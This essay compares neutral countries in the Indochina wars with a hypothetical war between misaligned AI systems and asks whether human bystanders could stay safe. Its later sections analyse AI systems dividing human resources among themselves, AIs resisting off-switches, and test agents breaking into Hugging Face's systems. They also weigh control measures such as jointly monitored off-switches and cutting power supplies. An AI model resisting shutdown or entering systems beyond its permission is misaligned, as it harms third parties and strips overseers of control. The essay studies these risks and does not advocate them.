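Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to lose their sovereignty, even after she controlled for power and alliances. She argues that each rival might prefer to leave the buffer alone but fears that the other will take it first, because neither can make a believable promise not to. A neutrality treaty is meant to solve this problem, but the 1962 agreement had no penalty that would have made North Vietnam's promise believable.

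The 2025 study *Political Geography and the Survival of States* tested another explanation, that territorial disputes cause countries both to become buffer states and to die. It found no support for this and confirmed Fazal's result. It also found that buffer states lose more of the wars they fight. In *State Death*, Fazal allows for rare exceptions, where something limits what the neighbours can do or what they want.

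Laos's location fits the theory better than its fate does. It kept its borders, its government and its seat at the United Nations throughout the war. Fazal writes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945, but that conquest became rare after that. She cites the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who argues that the rule against conquest helped prolong civil wars because outsiders backed factions in weak states instead of seizing land. North Vietnam and the United States did much the same in Laos. Fazal measures whether a state survives, and a state can survive even when a large part of its population is killed or driven from home.

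### Why neutral countries look less safe than they are

Governments rarely neutralize a country that nobody is fighting over. *Neutrality Engaged Credible and Useful* (2024) describes neutrality as always being a response to conflict and polarization. A high failure rate among neutral countries may therefore reflect the danger they were already in rather than the effect of neutrality.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose rival powers compete over 20 of 100 small countries and ignore the other 80. Without a treaty, war reaches 60 percent of the contested countries and 5 percent of the rest. The powers neutralize ten of the contested countries by treaty, which lowers the risk of war in those ten to 40 percent.

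| | Countries | Reached by war | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralized | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Contested, no treaty | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Quiet, no treaty | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All without a treaty | 90 | 10 | 11% |

Neutralization prevented two wars in ten here, but a historian who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that it makes war nearly four times as likely.

The opposite bias is also possible. Mongolia told the United Nations in 2015 that it wished to be regarded as neutral. It has no treaty recognizing its neutrality, but Modern Diplomacy's *What a ‘Neutralization’ of Ukraine Actually Means* (2022) points out that this does not matter because nobody disputes the claim. Counting such countries as successes would make declaring neutrality look more effective than it is.

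A similar doubt applies to Afghanistan. Cronin argues in *Neutralization as a Sustainable Approach to Afghanistan* that the country avoided internal strife best when it was a buffer outside all alliances. But outside powers may have left it alone in those periods because they had less reason to interfere, in which case its neutrality was partly a result of the calm.

### Four conditions for neutrality to hold

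The cases suggest that four conditions help a neutral country stay out of a war. The most useful is that no belligerent needs its territory, or that the belligerent can get what it needs without invading. It also helps if outsiders can see and prove violations, if a strong country gains from enforcing the neutrality, and if the neutral country can inflict serious losses on a violator.

| Country | No belligerent needs the territory | Violations can be seen and proved | A strong party gains from enforcement | The neutral can make violation costly | Result |
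|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1955–1991 | Yes, in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held, untested by war |
| Belgium, 1870 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Belgium, 1914 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Invaded |
| Switzerland, 1940–45 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Held, with concessions |
| Sweden, 1940–45 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Held, with large concessions |
| Laos, 1962–75 | No | Partly | No | No | Failed |
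| Cambodia, 1957–70 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Failed |

These scores are judgements, and knowing the outcomes makes it easier to choose scores that fit them. Seven famous cases also cannot show how much each condition matters. But Belgium is a fairly clean comparison, because little changed between 1870 and 1914 except the German army's need to cross it. Proof and a strong guarantor did not protect Belgium once that need was great.

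Switzerland had no guarantor after France fell, since Britain could not have sent it an army. But it controlled railway tunnels that Germany wanted to use, and it could destroy them. The tunnels were valuable only while they worked, so Germany did better by paying to use them. Fazal's finding of little connection between a state's power and its survival does not rule out that the Swiss army mattered, because general measures of power leave out whether a country can destroy the particular thing an invader wants.

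Laos had no leverage comparable to the tunnels, because the Ho Chi Minh Trail operated without the Lao government's help. Sihanouk had similar leverage in that he controlled the arms traffic through his port, but he did not control the base areas.

### Would an open alliance have been safer?

Defenders of neutrality can argue that it failed but did less harm than an alliance would have. South Vietnam was openly allied with the United States, though not by formal treaty, and more than half a million American troops were fighting there at the peak. North Vietnam still conquered it in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops left.

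South Vietnam received the most bombs of any country in the war, but it had many more people than Laos. The table shows tonnage per person, using rough populations for the late 1960s.

| Country | Position | Tons of American bombs | Population | Tons per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | Neutral by treaty | 2 million | 2 million | 1.0 |
| South Vietnam | Backed by the United States | 4 million | 17 million | 0.24 |
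| Cambodia | Neutral until 1970, then backed by the United States | 500,000 | 7 million | 0.07 |
| North Vietnam | At war with the United States | 1 million | 19 million | 0.05 |

By this measure, neutral Laos was bombed about four times as heavily as South Vietnam. Wehrle gives a Lao population of roughly three million, which would lower the Lao figure to about 0.7, still far above the others. Bombs per person is a crude measure, because much of the bombing in Laos hit thinly populated mountains.

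The death tolls do not clearly show that neutrality saved lives either. Common estimates put South Vietnam's dead at about 250,000 soldiers and 200,000 to 430,000 civilians, or roughly 3 to 4 percent of the population. The usual figure for Laos, a tenth of the population, is poorly sourced. Cambodia's civil war killed up to about 4 percent of Cambodians, nearly all of them after the country had taken a side.

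But South Vietnam is an imperfect comparison, because the war was fought over it and Hanoi meant to rule it whatever alliances the South made. Thailand was also an American ally, and American bombers flew from its bases throughout the war, yet no North Vietnamese army invaded it. Thailand lay across the Mekong from the supply route, and Hanoi had no claim to it. The difference between the two countries suggests that location mattered more than alliance.

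The case for neutrality is fairly strong for Cambodia, because the war spread so quickly once Lon Nol turned against the Vietnamese. If Sihanouk had joined the Americans in 1965, the war would probably have spread five years earlier, even if American aid had given him a better army than Lon Nol's.

The case is weaker for Laos, which bore many of the burdens of an American alliance after 1964 while remaining officially neutral. An open alliance might have brought American divisions into the Mekong valley and split the country, as the Thai government wanted. That could have protected the towns along the river, but it would have left the Trail in communist hands and under American bombs.

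Siding with Hanoi would not have stopped the Americans from bombing the Trail either. It might have spared the Plain of Jars, which they bombed largely to support one side in the civil war. But in 1961 a communist victory in Laos was the event most likely to bring an American invasion, so a Lao government that sided with Hanoi then would have risked a larger war than the one it was trying to avoid.

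## Would neutrality protect people in a war between AI systems?

Suppose several AI systems of roughly equal power are fighting one another. Each pursues its own goals, and no government controls any of them. A large group of people supports none of the systems and asks all of them to leave it alone.

No such war has happened, so any answer must rely on argument and comparison with human wars. These suggest that a declaration of neutrality would do little to protect the people who made it. Their safety would depend much more on whether the systems needed anything they had, and on whether anyone had built a powerful system to care about them.

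Neutrality law would apply to a war between governments that use AI, so that would be a more familiar problem than a war between AI systems outside any government's control. Such systems are not states and have signed no treaties, so the Hague rules would not bind them. For governments, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends a standoff modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect disabling sabotage. It calls a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. Such mistrust was only part of the trouble in Laos, where North Vietnam kept its troops mainly because it needed the supply route to the South.

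### How rivalry might protect people

*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments about the dangers of AI. Some optimists expect powerful entities with conflicting interests to keep each other in check, and expect defensive AI systems to be at least as smart as any attacker. One speaker thought a superintelligent AI would be so far beyond humans that it would have no reason to fight over human concerns.

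That last argument would not have helped the Lao. North Vietnam and the United States brought the war to eastern Laos because of a supply route, not a quarrel with the people who lived there.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a more detailed hopeful case. It assumes that the AI is misaligned (its goals differ from ours), acquisitive and stronger than humans. But if several such systems control different areas, people can move from one to another. A system that takes everything drives its people away and loses what they would have produced later, a check the paper calls a "market for theft". In a made-up example, if the people under one system produce 100 units a year, it can take all 100 once, or take 30 every year and have more by the fourth year.

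The paper then supposes that people have nowhere to go. They can still threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave nothing to steal. A patient system would therefore do better to pay in advance for goods it could have taken.

Both arguments hold only if the AI wants what people make and has no easier way to get it. When villagers in Laos fled, they put little pressure on either belligerent, because neither depended on their harvests. An army can use a road through empty country just as well. Cambodia was closer to the economic model, since the Vietnamese communists bought large amounts of rice there and paid to use the port.

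People might also try to play the AI systems against each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions this strategy but proves results only for a single AI facing a single group of humans. For several systems, it conjectures that if even one of them would gain from confrontation, every equilibrium includes some conflict. The first attack could force the others, human or machine, to react. Sihanouk played the two blocs against each other for years with some success, but he controlled aid agreements and a port that they wanted.

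### Rules that cover AI systems but not people

Another hope is that AI systems would need property rights and laws to deal with each other, and that these would protect people too. A system that robbed humans might look like a thief to its trading partners. A system might also have reason to support a rule against robbing the weak, because newer systems would one day make it obsolete.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the first part of this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think two AIs could promise not to touch each other's property without making the same promise to us. If a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours do not conclude that he will steal from them.

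Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have ways of making deals that humans lack. Two systems might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves so that others could check their intentions, or jointly build a third system that both trusted. People could not take part in these deals because they could not tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

They illustrate the result with a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. They predict that the humans living there would end up with nearly all the power, although nobody could say when or how. The comparison somewhat understates people's advantages over mice, because people can write laws and switch off machines, and would start with control of the courts and power stations. It becomes more convincing if people let AI systems run those institutions.

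The example of the farmer and his hen shows that a rule for AIs alone is possible, but not that AIs would choose it. The argument from obsolescence gives them some reason to protect weaker parties. It is weaker as a reason to protect humans, because a rule that protected only old AI systems would serve the same purpose equally well.

Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether there would be rival AI systems. One system might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, or several might merge or build a common successor. They call this hard to predict. If it happened, people could no longer rely on one system to restrain another.

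Even a lasting balance of power among AI systems would not be a balance between them and people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that humans and AIs could reach a mutually beneficial agreement, but that it would depend on both sides having power. It notes that large imbalances of power between human groups have usually ended badly for the weaker one. The balance between the superpowers helped produce the 1962 agreement, but did not give the Lao government the strength to enforce it.

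### A peace at other people's expense

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war from political science. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of it should leave both better off than fighting. They go to war anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if neither can trust the other to keep to a deal.

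The model doesn't include a bystander, but a simple extension with invented numbers shows the danger. Two equally strong AI systems compete for 100 units of resources, 10 of which belong to people. A war would destroy 20 units and give the remaining 80 to the winner.

| Outcome | Expected result for each system | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| War | 40 | 0 |
| Peace that spares people | 45 | 10 |
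| Peace that divides people's share | 50 | 0 |

Both systems prefer a peace that spares people to a war. They do even better by dividing what people own, unless each system would lose more than 5 from taking it, through resistance, lost trade or damage to something it values. If people owned more than 20, the systems would prefer war to sparing them. The systems therefore give up less by leaving people alone when those people have few resources, although such people also have less to resist with.

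Sihanouk feared that Thailand and Vietnam would agree to divide Cambodia between them. If AI systems are good at making deals with one another, they may fight less, but people left out of those deals could still lose everything.

### Would they agree on limits to the fighting?

If war begins, people would want the two sides to keep away from their homes. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem with the following payoffs, listing the first side's result first.

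| | Second side wages total war | Second side limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| **First side wages total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **First side limits the war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best if both limit the war, and worst if it limits the war alone. If the first side thinks there is a chance *q* that the second will limit the war, restraint is worth 0.4*q* to it and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2*q*. Restraint is better only when *q* is above one half, so both sides will limit the war only if each thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

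Human enemies often reach that confidence through what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious places to stop that both sides recognise, such as a coastline, a border or a ban on poison gas. These work best when both sides have the same thing to lose. For example, a government can spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return.

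Goldstein is writing about a war between AI and humanity. Two AI systems at war would be more alike than AI and humans are, and might easily agree not to destroy each other's data centres. Their similarity would not by itself protect people, since neither system would have people of its own at risk. But Goldstein notes that many data centres may be inside cities, so such an agreement would incidentally protect the people living nearby. Without it, they would be living next to a military target.

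Goldstein's remedies are meant to create the missing symmetry. Humans could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a computing cluster. The territory might also reduce the systems' need for human land. The price list would work only if people could destroy a cluster in return, and a group that can do that is no longer a harmless bystander. Goldstein also limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks such models do not apply to a much stronger system, just as they do not apply to a person stepping on an anthill.

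### Power stations, computers and networks

Four conditions have helped neutral countries stay out of wars, and the most useful is that no belligerent needs their territory. Laos failed to meet this condition, and people probably would too in a war between AI systems, because AI systems depend on power stations, data centres and cables that people own. A system short of computing power would have a reason to seize them, and its rival would have a reason to destroy them first.

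The systems might need people's property less if they built their own power stations and chip factories. But people would then have less to bargain with, because what makes them a target can also give them leverage. Railway tunnels gave the Swiss such leverage, although the Ho Chi Minh Trail gave the Lao none.

At first, power stations and chip factories would be more like the Swiss tunnels, because they need skilled human staff who could refuse to work. If AI systems learned to operate and repair them with robots, they would become more like the Trail. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* proposes that people withhold their output, but doing so would then lose most of its effect.

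People could also keep the ability to switch the systems off. Goldstein expects AI systems to resist this, because agreeing to an off-switch weakens a system in every later dispute. In a war between several systems, each would also have to worry that a rival might persuade or force people to use the switch against it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* suggests off-switches that several parties monitor jointly, so that nobody can misuse them. That would reduce the worry, provided the monitors stayed out of the war.

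Withholding anything also requires people to act together, because a single company could undermine everyone's neutrality by selling computing power to one side. During the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, Tulip Systems, an American web-hosting company with a Georgian founder, offered its help to the Georgian foreign ministry. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) says the company's servers were then attacked. It does not say that Russia was responsible, but it describes the company's help as a possible breach of American neutrality.

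### Who would notice a violation, and who would punish it?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of other outside organisations. This was not a war between AI systems, but it did harm third parties. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, so even a developer can be slow to notice what its own agents are doing.

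In a war, people might do better to rely on the rival systems to watch each other. A system that caught its enemy using a neutral data centre would have a reason to expose it. But the United States and North Vietnam watched each other closely in Laos, and for years both pretended that the 1962 agreement was in force. People would also need a way to check an accusation, since a belligerent could invent one to justify its own attack.

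A joint inspection team of AI systems from both sides could avoid some of this. AI inspectors that could examine each other's reasoning might agree on what had happened more easily than Canada and Poland did on the Control Commission in Laos. People would still find it hard to trust the result if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humans could not detect a dishonest design.

Punishing violations of neutrality would be harder than proving them. The best hope is that one system would defend people to keep a rival from taking their resources, as Britain was ready to defend Belgium in 1870. But the same motive could lead it to seize those resources first, which is the danger Fazal describes for buffer states. It might also destroy the resources, which would deny them to its rival without requiring it to protect anyone.

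### The law on neutral computer networks

The closest existing rules are in the Tallinn Manual, which sets out how international law applies to attacks through computer networks. Schmitt explains in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that its experts restated the law as it stood in June 2016 and did not propose new law. The manual does not bind governments. *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict* notes that the few states whose military manuals cover cyber warfare do not generally follow the Tallinn Manual, although nobody disputes that neutrality matters in such conflicts.

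Some lawyers argue that the United Nations Charter no longer permits compulsory neutrality, or that states have let the old rules lapse, according to *Mandatory Neutrality Law* (Tang, 2026). So these rules are unsettled even for disputes between governments.

The main difficulty is that the Hague Convention allows messages to cross neutral territory but not munitions, and an attack sent over the internet resembles both. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that sending a cyber weapon through a neutral country's network broke the rules. But the neutral country had to stop the transmission only if it knew about it and was able to stop it. France and the United States see no violation if the attack passes through without any effect there.

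Governments have reason to limit the duty. The internet consists of about 100,000 separate networks, and the parts of one message can take different routes across them. Austria points out that to know everything happening on its networks, a neutral state would have to monitor them so heavily that it might violate human rights. Switzerland could ban all private transmitting equipment in September 1940, but a country that disconnected itself from the internet today would do much greater harm to its economy than that ban did.

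To see how these rules might work in a war between AI systems, imagine a data centre on the edge of a city in a neutral country. One of the warring systems rents computers there through a front company and uses them to attack its rival. The operator believes it is serving an ordinary customer, and the government knows nothing about the arrangement.

Under the Austrian view, the government has to stop only activities it knows about or should know about, so it may have done nothing wrong. But the rival is still under attack from the building. The legal guide *Neutrality* explains that, under rule 153 of the Tallinn Manual, if a neutral fails to stop a violation, the injured side could be entitled to use force against the neutral's own computer infrastructure. The legal scholar Joshua Kastenberg has argued that this could include physically attacking a country's communications equipment if the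 country "cannot or does not" halt the attack. Few scholars go that far, but their position would leave the people of this city as exposed as Cambodians were under John Stevenson's argument for the 1970 invasion.

Neutrality also offers weak protection against harm that spills over from neighbouring countries. France says that belligerents must not cause harmful effects to digital infrastructure in a neutral country. The Tallinn experts were less strict. They thought foreseeable spill-over might break the law, but each case had to be judged separately, and states would not give up a legitimate attack over trivial effects. An AI system that gave little weight to human welfare could classify a great deal of harm as trivial.

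### What AI systems might do better than governments

AI systems might be able to make promises that others can verify. If the other governments could have inspected North Vietnam's plans in 1962, they would have known before signing that it meant to keep the Trail. Proof alone would not have stopped North Vietnam, but reliable promises could prevent some wars, and people would then escape the fighting even if the parties ignored them when setting the terms of the peace.

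People might also build AI systems that value human life for its own sake. Such a system would count people's deaths as a loss, whereas Hanoi and Washington lost little when Lao or Cambodian villagers died. This is the most important difference from the Indochina wars. In the bargaining example, the system would refuse to divide people's share if it valued their safety at more than the 5 units it could gain.

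However, war could put such a system at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. For example, a system that refused to fight near cities would give its rivals an advantage. People could partly offset this by giving it electricity, computers and skilled work that they denied to the others. But they would then be taking a side, which would give the other systems a reason to attack them.

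Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off the money for it. Human institutions could keep similar power over AI systems for as long as they controlled the supply of electricity and chips. But Congress acted more than four years after the first secret B-52 raid. AI systems that make decisions in fractions of a second could do enormous damage in far less time, so people would need to have a way to cut off these supplies in place before a war began.
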